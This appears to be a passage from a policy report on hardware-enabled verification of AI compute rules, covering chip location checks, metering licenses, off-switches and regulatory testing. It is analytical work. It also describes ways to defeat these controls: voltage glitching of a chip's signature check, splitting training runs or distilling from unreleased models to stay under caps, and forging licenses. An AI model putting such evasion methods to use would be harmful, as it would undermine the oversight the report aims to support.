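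A decoy with a stolen key would pass both attestation and the timed check. But each chip has its own key, so an attacker who wanted to move 10,000 chips would have to steal 10,000 keys. Key theft is therefore less of a threat to export controls, which aim to stop large numbers of chips, than to a treaty that must detect a small secret cluster.

Tee and Happel suggest identifying a chip by the tiny physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model, instead of by a key. Their program makes many parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. Each starting number, or seed, given to the program produces a different pattern. The manufacturer would record patterns for many seeds before sale, and the verifier would later use each seed only once, so that the owner could not replay an old pattern.

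They ran the program 10 times with each of two seeds on each of 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs, for 480 runs. A single new run identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5 percent). Taking the better match from two runs raised the figure to 100 percent (interval 98.5 to 100 percent).

That is a promising result from a small sample. At 98.8 percent accuracy, each round of checks on a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would misidentify about 1,200 of them, and 100,000 chips are harder to tell apart than 24. The researchers have not yet established whether the patterns survive shipping, restarts and changes in temperature, or whether an attacker could imitate them.

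Timing is a bigger obstacle because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while a location check measures milliseconds. An owner who made the program run 1 percent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, almost enough for a signal to travel from Singapore to Beijing and back.

The recording stage would also take a long time. Checking a chip with a new seed every day for three years requires about 1,095 recorded patterns. At eight runs per pattern, as in the experiment, recording them would take about seven hours per chip before it leaves the factory. Weekly checks would cut this to about an hour. For now, fingerprinting is better as an occasional second check on a suspect chip than as a replacement for keys.

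### Replacing a broken signature scheme

A stolen key compromises one chip, but a flaw in the mathematics of a signature scheme could compromise every chip that uses it. A scheme is secure only as long as nobody can work out a private key from the matching public key. Anyone who found a practical way to do that could forge reports from any chip that uses the scheme, without touching the chip.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithms and gives no methods, so it does not establish whether the signatures in AI chips are affected. The companies said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand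 attacks by quantum computers.

Even without those details, the statement is a good reason to make signature schemes replaceable. An AI chip sold in 2026 may still be running in 2029, and nobody can promise that its signatures will stay secure that long.

Replacing a scheme requires changes to the verifier and the chip. The verifier has to update its software, which is easy. The chip needs a new private key, a new certificate, and firmware that can use the new scheme. Its security processor must also be powerful enough to run the scheme.

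Issuing the certificate is the difficult part because the manufacturer must first confirm that the request comes from the genuine chip, and the chip's only proof may be a signature under the old scheme. Attackers who can forge that signature can also request certificates. The manufacturer therefore has to switch schemes before the old one fails, or have installed a second key based on different mathematics in the chip at the factory.

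Firmware updates have a similar problem. A chip uses a public key, often built permanently into its circuits, to check that an update is genuine. If the key's signature scheme fails, attackers could write firmware that the chip would accept, and the manufacturer could not remotely replace a built-in key. A backup key would also help here, but designers must include it before the chip is made.

A new signature scheme can also affect the location check. ML-DSA, one of the newer US standards, produces signatures of 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 to 96 bytes for common older ones. Larger signatures make the chip's reply slower to send. In one *5G CATS* simulation, a verifier could safely check a chip from up to 1,730 km away when the reply was 103 bytes, but only 1,510 km when it was 4.7 kilobytes. After such a change, every time limit would need recalculating.

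### Why a rule should not fix one design

Suppose a rule required every exported chip to use a named signature scheme and reply to a landmark server within 10 milliseconds. That limit would be needlessly strict in Singapore, because Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 2,000 km away, and any reply within 13 milliseconds shows that the chip is not there.

The same limit would be far too loose in Seoul. A reply would have to arrive in under 4 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao, about 600 km away, and in about a third of a millisecond to rule out North Korea, about 50 km away. Few ordinary connections could meet the second limit.

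A better rule would state what the time limit must achieve, for example that a reply must arrive too soon to have come from any restricted territory, even at the speed of light in a vacuum. The verifier could then calculate the limit for each site. Where no practical limit would work, as in Seoul, the operator would have to provide other evidence, such as an inspection.

The rule would still need some firm technical requirements. Every challenge must be new and unpredictable, or an owner could pass by resending an old reply. The chip itself must sign the reply, because an owner could alter anything that the host server signs on the chip's behalf. These requirements apply to any design, so a regulator can safely make them permanent. The names of signature schemes belong in a list that the regulator can change quickly.

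A rule could also require manufacturers to demonstrate, on a sample of chips before sale, that they can move chips to a new signature scheme within a set period, perhaps 90 days. Chips already in use are harder to update, because owners who are hiding something will not install the update. The verifier could set a date after which it treats any chip still using the old scheme as unverified.

Finally, the rule has to set the consequences of a failed check. Compliant chips may fail often, so one missed reply should lead only to another check. Repeated failures could lead to questions and then a visit. If the regulator later wanted chips to shut down automatically after failed checks, it would first need false-alarm rates from thousands of real chips, at sites with both good and bad connections.

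## Can chips measure and limit what they compute?

A regulator needs compute metering to tell whether a chip is helping to train an unreported model, because a location check cannot show this. Preventing such training requires a way to slow the chip down or switch it off. Engineers have published detailed designs for both, but Ansari found in April 2026 that nobody had yet fabricated the two leading designs or tested them against physical attacks.

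### From one chip to a training run

Modern GPUs already track much of the data needed to meter computation. O'Gara and colleagues list clock cycles, arithmetic operations, energy use and data transfers among the possible measures. Connecting those measurements to a particular model is much harder.

To tell whether a training run has crossed a compute threshold, a regulator has to know which chips worked together and on what, because a single chip's operation count doesn't show either. The 2023 US executive order required a report at 10^26 operations. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, a plausible rate for an H100, about 29,000 chips would need 100 days to reach that level. Each chip's counter would then read about 3.5 × 10^21, and it might read much the same after 100 days of answering customers' questions.

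Developers could exploit that gap. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) give the example of a company that claims to use only 20 percent of its data center for training when it is using the whole site to train one model. A company could also split the work. Ansari describes a RAND game-theory model in which the 5.8 × 10^23 operations used to train BLOOM, an open language model, could pass as 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations each.

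Software can help tell AI training from other work. Classifiers that use data such as power draw and network traffic have identified training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures. But that result comes from cooperative settings, and Ansari found no systematic test against users who disguise what they are doing.

### Licenses that run out

A chip with the kind of operating license that CNAS proposed stops working unless someone keeps renewing the license. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described a metered version in a 2024 working paper on hardware-enabled mechanisms. Their system licenses a chip for a set amount of work, counts that work with a meter, and throttles the chip to 1 percent of its normal performance when the license runs out.

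Intel already sells processors with functions that customers unlock by buying a license, so the basic technique is familiar. But an attacker would gain much more from breaking the locks on 10,000 AI chips than from unlocking a processor function.

Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) presented a version for existing chips and estimated that a firmware update could deliver it within a year if the chips had certain common security features. O'Gara and colleagues explain how the design guards against obvious ways to cheat. The regulator signs each license, and the chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that the owner cannot alter, so it rejects forged licenses. Each license names one chip, so the owner cannot use it on others. Each license also carries a serial number, and the chip rejects any license numbered lower than the last one it used.

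The allowance is measured in clock cycles, which are easy to count and roughly proportional to the number of operations. A chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second uses about 130 trillion a day, so a license for 3.9 quadrillion cycles would last 30 days of continuous use. A thief who took the chip a day after renewal would have 29 days of computing left. Daily licenses would leave the thief with at most a day of computing, but an honest operator could then lose the use of its chips whenever the licensing service failed for a day.

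A clock-cycle license also counts down the same way for all work. A hospital's image analysis uses up the allowance just as a forbidden training run does, so the regulator needs other evidence to decide whose license to renew.

One successful attack on the chip's start-up check can defeat the firmware version. In the usual method, described by Petrie and Aarne, the attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using these licenses as a "pause button" for AI development worldwide, and also treats forged licenses as a key risk.

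According to Ansari, RAND's working paper also noted that the H100's protections do not stop physical attacks on the GPU. Kulp later helped lead the workshop report by O'Gara and colleagues, which suggests running the monitoring on a few well-protected components so that there is less to defend. The same reasoning favors simple, narrow mechanisms, such as one that only counts clock cycles and enforces a single limit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also favors narrow-purpose hardware. It concludes that, with serious effort, states could verify rules on data center AI within a few years if they installed such hardware and built a jointly verified data center for confidential checks.

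### Where to put the meter

Ansari compares three designs for on-chip metering. The cheapest reuses the performance counters already in Nvidia's H100, which record operations, memory use, data transfers and power. RAND's working paper suggested adding logic that would stop the chip at a maximum set by its license. But engineers created these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers this the weakest design against a hostile owner. It would suit domestic regulation, where cloud companies mostly cooperate and face penalties for lying.

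A second design spreads the control across the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of small security blocks, each in charge of some minor but necessary function, such as routing data left or right. Each block works on its own:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner.
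3. The authority signs a license for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip no longer computes correctly.

The chip stops working unless its authorization is renewed, because a shutdown command cannot reliably reach a smuggled chip in a shielded room.

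This design's strength is its redundancy. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the adjacent circuits, and repeat this on every chip. Unlike attestation, the main version also stores no secret on the chip, so an attacker has no key to extract.

The blocks would take up little of the chip, so space is unlikely to rule out this design. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks the estimate leaves little margin, because protection against voltage attacks and against eavesdropping on a circuit's power use also takes transistors. But even if each block needed four times as many, the blocks would use only 2 percent of the chip's transistors.

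Operating it could be harder. Petrie assumes in one calculation that each block needs two licenses a day. At that rate, a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second. A power cut would also reset every allowance to zero, so a data center could not restart until new licenses arrived. Ansari's main criticism is that the blocks are exposed all over the chip, with no single protective boundary around them. The blocks also limit computation without recording what it was for, so they could not be used to prove how much went into a given model.

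### Counting with a guarantee processor

The third design could produce that proof. It puts one guarantee processor on the path that data takes into and out of the accelerator, inside a protective enclosure. Petrie and Aarne explain how such processors could add up the operations behind a model across a whole data center.

When one accelerator sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches a log of every accelerator that could have contributed to the data, with a count of operations for each. The receiving accelerator's guarantee processor adds any new entries to its own log. If both logs list the same accelerator, it keeps the higher count.

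Logging each chip's operations separately prevents double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips passed along only a running total, the first would add the returned 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With separate entries, the total is correctly 3,000. A log for a million accelerators would be only about 30 megabytes.

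A developer might still try to evade a cap on computation per run by finishing one run, saving the model, and loading it into a "new" run as outside data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require developers to explain large inputs or wait before using them. With a cap of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, a developer would need ten runs and about two and a half years to reach 10^27.

Ansari objects that nobody has established how much performance would suffer if all of a chip's data had to pass through another processor. Petrie and Aarne give a rough estimate of part of this loss, calculated from published chip speeds rather than measured. Encrypting all traffic on an H100's fastest links to other chips would take the equivalent of about 3 percent of its computing power, and encrypting only the slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5 percent. These figures do not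 settle how much delay the extra step would add.

One enclosed processor is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but it is also a single point of failure. An attacker who takes control of it can make the chip report anything.

### Sealing the enclosure

The guarantee processor can be trusted only as far as its enclosure protects it from tampering. Tamper-evident seals suit agreements that allow inspections, but they do not stop an owner who no longer cares about being caught. Against such an owner, Petrie and Aarne describe tamper-responsive enclosures, which use sensors such as a fine conducting mesh to detect a breach. The enclosure would then destroy the chip, perhaps by discharging a capacitor through it.

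A false alarm would also destroy the chip. The enclosure must keep tools out while still releasing the chip's heat, which is up to 1,200 watts for a single Nvidia B200. Builders could seal a whole rack instead of each chip, which would probably be quicker to design. But then staff might have to open the enclosure whenever a part failed, and an intruder who got in once would reach every GPU inside.

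Some sealed security devices are already on the market. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken these devices, but Petrie and Aarne thought a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

That cost matters because, as with key theft, an attacker would have to repeat the work on every chip. Ansari therefore argues that protection only needs to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and to leave evidence when a state cheats. A more serious threat from states is a backdoor inserted during design or manufacturing, which could compromise an entire production run.

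### Limits on links between chips

Training a leading model usually requires thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly, so a government could limit the chips' connections instead of their computation. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In RAND's "fixed set", a group of chips can exchange data at full speed with one another but only slowly with anything outside. With an adjustable cap, each chip checks the identity of the others and connects to no more than a permitted number of them, which a regulator can change. Chips fail often in large data centers, so a fixed set would need a secure way to admit replacements.

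Ansari cites a proposal to keep outside connections below 1 gigabyte a second. An H100's fastest links carry 900 gigabytes a second. If a group of chips with a single 1-gigabyte-a-second link were training a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, sending one full update would take about 33 minutes. That is far too slow for ordinary training, where chips exchange updates every few seconds.

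But newer methods exchange updates much less often. Developers of the INTELLECT-1 model synchronized their machines only once every 38 minutes, so even this limit might not stop such methods. Startups have used them to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with leading models, which are far larger.

Link limits have another weakness that licenses do not. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to join separate groups of chips might need to compromise only the few devices that pass updates between them, rather than every chip. Ansari rates on-chip link limits as speculative and found no published analysis of what limit would block frontier training without restricting other scientific computing.

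### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's study covers 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. It draws on research from 2022 to 2026 and sorts the mechanisms on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which engineers use to describe how close an invention is to routine use.

| Class | What it means | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
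| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | 8 | Cloud providers' records, physical inspection |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | 7 | Location checks by software, chip registries |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | 8 | On-chip metering, guarantee processors, off-switches |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | 3 | On-chip link limits, training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval |

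The entries total 26 because six mechanisms have versions in two classes. Ansari rated each mechanism by its most advanced publicly documented version and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature, without an expert panel, and chip companies or intelligence agencies may have made progress in secret.

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature. Ansari names six as the core of a treaty system, and four of them still require R&D: on-chip metering, proof of how a developer trained a model, guarantee processors, and hardware off-switches. The other two are physical inspection, which is possible now, and controls on the chip supply chain, which are possible now or soon. A treaty could therefore start before the new hardware is ready, but inspectors would have trouble establishing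 how much computation went into a model. For domestic rules, Ansari advises governments to fund the missing technology instead of writing laws that assume it exists.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a somewhat more optimistic assessment of guarantee processors. It rates their feasibility as medium and estimates that they would take two to five years, partly because inspectors could add them to existing chips.

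Some components have working versions. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use. They also describe efforts by the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab to produce signed records of the software and data behind a model. Such records could show what a machine ran, but they would not prevent the owner from running something else.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method that requires no changes to the AI chip. Equipment at the edge of a cluster would record fingerprints of the data going in and out, for checking on separate machines. The paper estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs producing 200 million tokens (word fragments) a second would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, which off-the-shelf equipment can handle. It argues that a single server or rack on each side would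 be enough for a realistic demonstration, which would make the idea much cheaper to test than a new chip.

Mistakes in a new chip would be expensive to correct. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that flawed security features could mean replacing millions of AI chips. It also finds that companies appear to design most high-performance chips without important precautions, such as having leading outside experts try to break their security. If a government required built-in meters before such testing, it could end up with millions of chips whose measurements it could not trust.

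### How long they would take

Ansari cites a CNAS estimate that the most demanding features would take five and a half to eight years in total. Using a different method, Petrie and Aarne reach a similar estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day chip makers start work. They allow one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on Epoch AI's data on Nvidia chips, for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development. This second stage would take longer if companies bought new chips more slowly.

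Petrie and Aarne wanted a system ready for large-scale use by 2027. That date is now unrealistic for hardware inside the chip. Equipment added to existing servers could arrive sooner, and firmware licensing sooner still, but a determined owner would have more opportunities to tamper with either.

### How quickly a fixed limit ages

Even a chip that measured its computation perfectly would need a limit to enforce, and a fixed limit would soon become too loose. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that improvements in algorithms make AI training about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, two years after a cap of 10^26 operations was set, a developer could stay under it and get results that would originally have taken 3.6 × 10^27 operations, 36 times the cap.

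Long development times make this worse. If designers built a fixed limit into the chips at the start of a project that took five and a half years, and efficiency kept growing sixfold a year, the limit would be about 19,000 times too high by the time the chips were widespread. The trend may not last that long, but even much slower growth would make the original limit useless.

Developers are already training strong models with less computation than many people assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. A cap at 10^26, the threshold in the 2023 executive order, would have allowed all of those models.

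Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the company's training computation had typically been too high. This is a reason to meter computation even when nobody knows where to set the cap, because outsiders who cannot estimate the figure correctly need some way to check it.

Developers can also get around a limit on training without any new discovery. Ansari describes how a company could train a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model below the threshold. Petrie and Aarne's log could reveal this if the teacher also ran on metered chips, because the record of its operations would stay attached to the data it produced. The log would help less with models that improve by computing longer when answering a question, since that computation happens after training.

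### Who may change the limit

The usual reply is that governments could lower the limit on programmable hardware as algorithms improve. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement of the guarantee processor idea, made this flexibility one of two essential requirements. The other was that nobody should be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device.

However, each time a government lowers the limit, it restricts smaller users. To allow only models as capable as those that 10^26 operations could produce at the start, it would have to cut the limit to about 2.8 × 10^24 operations after two years. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example would fall to about 800, a number that many more companies and universities can afford. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) uses an economic model from RAND to make the related point that more actors have a reason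 to acquire a dangerous capability as the cost of reproducing it falls. The regulator would then be watching more people and restricting more harmless work.

The greater drawback is that if somebody else can lower a chip's limit later, the owner has to trust that party for as long as the chip is in use. An owner who buys a chip with a permanent limit at least knows what the limit is. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that a time-limited license for general use is effectively a remote off-switch.

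Requiring several parties to sign each change, as flexHEG does, would spread that power but make changes harder. Suppose five governments control the cap and four must approve any change. Any two could then block every update, and each year of deadlock would make the cap about six times weaker. If two signatures were enough, the cap would be easy to update, but two governments could cut off the computing power of the other three.

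Petrie and Aarne suggest a compromise in which a smaller majority could adjust a number within an agreed range, but only a larger one could change the system itself. For example, the five governments might let any three of them lower the cap by up to a factor of six each year, and require four for any other change. Owners would then know how far a bare majority could lower the cap in a given year.

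A government that regulates only its own companies has an easier option. It can set the threshold in a regulation, require companies to report what their meters record, and penalize those that exceed it. It could change the threshold without sending a command to the chips, and companies could challenge the change in court.

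## Can a regulator tell whether an outcome has been achieved?

A performance standard works only if someone can tell whether operators meet it. That is hard in an AI data center because the harms are rare or hidden. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, and an unreported training run looks much like ordinary work from outside the building. The regulator has to rely on a test, or on a proxy such as electricity use, and an operator may learn to satisfy either without achieving the required outcome.

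### How performance standards fail

Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, argued that performance standards can work badly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), Coglianese's summary of that article in The Regulatory Review, describes four problems. Companies and campaigners may fight over a flexible rule in court as much as over a rigid one. Companies may cheat, and they may also meet the letter of a standard while defeating its purpose, which Coglianese compares to teaching to the test. Regulators may concentrate on one goal and overlook others.

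Medicine bottles are an example of the last problem. US regulators required containers that children could not easily open, but adults struggled with them too, and some left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Similarly, a 35-second limit on stopping AI jobs might lead a company to cut the power so abruptly that investigators lose the logs they need.

Coglianese accepts that these problems can arise with any kind of rule. The cases below show how performance standards can fail, but they do not establish that such standards fail more often than equipment mandates.

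### Volkswagen passed the test and not the road

For nearly seven years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met US pollution limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. The cars' software detected when they were connected to laboratory monitors and, once the test was over, switched the engine to a mode that gave more power and better fuel economy but polluted more. Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that emissions on the road were more than 40 times the limit and that the resulting judgment against the company was $14.7 billion.

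In the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested truck engines at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. Manufacturers built engines that passed, but after the trucks had been on the open road for a while, the engines' computers changed the fuel mix and emissions rose. The trucks released more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The EPA sued in 1998, and the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million.

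The law already banned "defeat devices" that switch off pollution controls outside of testing, but the EPA's laboratory test was too predictable to detect one. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* recounts that Volkswagen's cheating was discovered because a small nonprofit paid a university researcher to test two of the company's cars on the road.

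An equipment mandate would probably not have prevented this. Many of the cars already had equipment for removing nitrogen oxides, but the software ran it less on the road. An inspector checking for required parts would have found them all in place. The mandate would also have had to cover the software, and someone would still have had to check what the software did outside the laboratory.

An AI company could cheat in a similar way on a standard for stopping jobs. If its control system could recognize a regulator's test orders, it could carry them out faster than real ones. Test orders should therefore be unannounced and look the same as real ones. The regulator should also study real incidents, because OpenAI's two-and-a-half-hour delay in September 2026 revealed more than any rehearsed test would have.

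### New Zealand's leaky buildings

In 1991 New Zealand replaced its detailed building codes with broad objectives. Builders then adopted a Mediterranean style of house with continuous, stucco-like cladding, untreated timber frames and no drainage gap behind the cladding. Rain got in, the timber stayed wet, and the frames rotted. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites estimates that the problem affected 22,000 to 89,000 homes and created liabilities of NZ$11.3 billion.

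In New Zealand, hardly anybody was testing buildings under the new building code. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May 2004) draws on two official inquiries to explain what went wrong. The code did not list shelter as an objective and gave few details on keeping out moisture. Local councils and private certifiers approved the buildings, but they could not judge how unfamiliar cladding would perform, and the law did not require inspections during construction. Developers could also choose where to build and who would certify the work, so approval standards fell.

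A stricter code requiring treated timber and a drainage gap would have prevented much of the rot, but the people writing it would have needed to know that both mattered. Building practice changed one step at a time, and few people foresaw the danger of combining the changes. May points out that cladding also leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where codes were more prescriptive. Vancouver suspended the cladding technique until Canada had updated its code. May concludes that New Zealand would still have had leaks under its old code, but that the authorities would very likely have dealt with them before they became a crisis.

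The damage took years to appear. By then, many of the builders' and architects' companies no longer existed, so local councils paid most of the bill. A neocloud could likewise close before anyone discovered that thieves had copied model weights from its machines. A regulator that relied on penalties would therefore have to require operators to carry insurance or deposit money in advance. Even that might not be enough. New Zealand required its certifiers to carry insurance, but insurers stopped offering it once the claims began.

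In 2004, New Zealand replaced its original system with one that Mumford's *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (2010) describes as still performance-based but more conservative. The economist Brent Layton questioned whether the 1991 reform had done more harm than good. Zuccollo and Hensen report his rough estimate that a productivity gain of 1.8 percent a year would have been enough to offset the cost of the leaks. That reasoning is more reassuring for houses, which owners can repair, than for stolen model weights, which nobody can reliably get back.

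### Staged attacks on nuclear plants

US nuclear plants face a similar measurement problem, because no terrorist attack has ever shown whether their defenses work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines an attacker that every plant must be able to defeat, and then tests plants with mock attacks based on that definition.

This definition, the design basis threat, has been in the NRC's rules since 1979. The text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, covers an armed assault, an insider, bombs in vehicles or boats, and a cyberattack. It resembles RAND's security levels but is legally binding. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* notes that the definition leaves out attacks from the air. A plant could defend itself successfully in every exercise and still be vulnerable to an attacker that the regulator chose not to include.

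The NRC has run these "force-on-force" exercises since 1991. At first it held one at each plant every eight years. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it shortened the interval to three years, which Congress later made the legal maximum.

Inspectors begin by studying the plant and playing out attacks on a model of it. With help from US Special Operations Command, they design an assault on the plant's apparent weak points. Mock attackers with simulated weapons then try to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. A second guard force defends the plant, while the regular guards stay out of the exercise and keep protecting the site.

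The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives results for 33 exercises in 2025, at 17 nuclear plants and one fuel facility. The NRC rated the defense effective in 30, ineffective in two and marginal in one. In the marginal exercise, the guards lost some of the target equipment but stopped the attackers before they destroyed a complete set. The NRC classed all eight ineffective exercises from 2018 through 2025 as findings of very low security significance, which seems mild for a failed defense.

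These results are better evidence about the industry as a whole than about any one plant. A plant with a 20 percent chance of losing each exercise would still win two in a row 64 percent of the time.

Plants appear to struggle more with cybersecurity, the closest parallel to AI data center security. It accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at nuclear plants in 2025, from 26 inspections. The NRC expects the number to fall as the plants' programs mature. The inspections also have problems, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) made nine recommendations to make them more effective, consistent and efficient.

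The NRC is giving plants more control over the exercises. Under *Staff Requirements* (2026), its April 2 decision, the NRC will stop conducting its own exercises after the cycle that ends in 2028. It will instead observe one that each plant conducts, and it will stop labeling exercises effective or ineffective. The staff paper behind the decision, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), argued that the labels had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenario planning. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), NRC official Jeremy Groom said that involving plants would make the scenarios more realistic because they knew their own facilities better than the agency did.

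Edwin Lyman, a nuclear safety expert, disagreed. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he called the new exercises "stage-managed" and said they created an unacceptable potential for conflicts of interest. The NRC's staff had also warned that people might doubt the independence of exercises that plants helped to design. The tests will also become narrower, because a scoring system the industry is developing will limit how many features of the defined threat one scenario can include, and the NRC will no longer stage certain tactics that are hard to simulate fairly.

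The loss of the labels may matter most for judging whether the standard works. The annual report to Congress will no longer count failed exercises, so the public will lose its simplest measure of the results. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule from June, would replace prescriptive requirements for physical security with performance-based ones. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal, which also covers matters such as drug testing, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) says the proposal would let owners "dramatically weaken" their protection. Plants with more freedom over their defenses need tougher independent tests, but the NRC plans to reduce independent testing while giving them that freedom.

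### Staged attacks on data centers

A regulator could adapt the older version of the nuclear program to test how well a data center protects model weights:

| Element | Nuclear plants, under the 2025 program | A possible version for data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The design basis threat | A team with a stated budget, skills and level of inside access |
| Target | Equipment that keeps the reactor safe | A dummy file, with the same size and protection as real weights |
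| Testers | A mock attack force, with military advice | Specialists whom the regulator chooses and the operator cannot dismiss |
| Protection during the test | Simulated weapons, and normal guards who stay out of the exercise | A list of systems that testers must not touch, and a person who can halt the test |
| Frequency | Every three years | Every year and after major changes, because software changes quickly |
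| Result | A rating from effective to ineffective | How far the testers got and how soon the operator noticed |

Nobody could stage a test on the scale of the billion-dollar attack that RAND's highest security level is meant to withstand. Testers could partly make up for their smaller resources by starting with an advantage, such as an employee's account or control of one machine inside the network. If they got a copy of the dummy file out, the operator would clearly have failed. If they didn't, that would be weaker evidence that the operator had succeeded, because a real attacker could spend far more time and money.

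Testing whether chips stay at their approved site would be cheaper. An inspector could arrange with one senior manager to remove ten chips, then time how long the operator's staff took to report them missing.

Both sides would have to agree on the rules beforehand, as a 2026 dispute illustrates. The security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customer details but no model weights. It also said Cathedral had exaggerated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, a program for outsiders who look for security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026).

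Both companies agreed that an intrusion had occurred, but they disagreed about how serious it was and whether Cathedral had followed the rules. The same intrusion could breach a standard for protecting customer data but be irrelevant to a standard for protecting model weights. Before an official test, the regulator should therefore decide which systems are included, what counts as success, what testers may do with any data they find, and who may publish the results. Testers who follow those terms would also need legal protection.

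### Measuring computation without new chips

Staged attacks test security, but they cannot show how much computation went into a model. Without special chip features, a regulator could look for evidence of that in billing records, electricity use and patterns in the work that machines do.

Billing records are the easiest to use, because cloud providers already keep them. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim under which a provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached a set fraction of a legal threshold. The provider would not need to see the customer's data or code. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, so a warning set at one quarter of that would come at about 17 million. But a customer who divided the run equally among five providers would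 use about 14 million at each and trigger no warning. To detect the run, the providers or a regulator would have to combine the records.

Electricity use is harder to hide. The 29,000 H100 chips needed to complete that run in 100 days would draw about 20 megawatts at full power, not counting cooling. By comparison, Ansari reports that training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared data center. If a regulator knows which chips a site has, it can use the electricity meter to estimate the most computation the site could have done. But climate simulations and financial models also use a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify such work as AI training.

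Classifying the work would help separate these uses. To build the classifiers that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy, researchers used data from sources such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains monitoring records from a university computing cluster. The classifiers used power consumption and network traffic for the cluster, and processor activity and memory traffic for individual machines.

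Even 95 percent accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 jobs are AI training, and that the classifier correctly identifies 95 percent of training jobs and 95 percent of other jobs. It would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so only about one flagged job in six would be training. Most of those training jobs would be legal, and the classifier cannot tell which ones break a rule.

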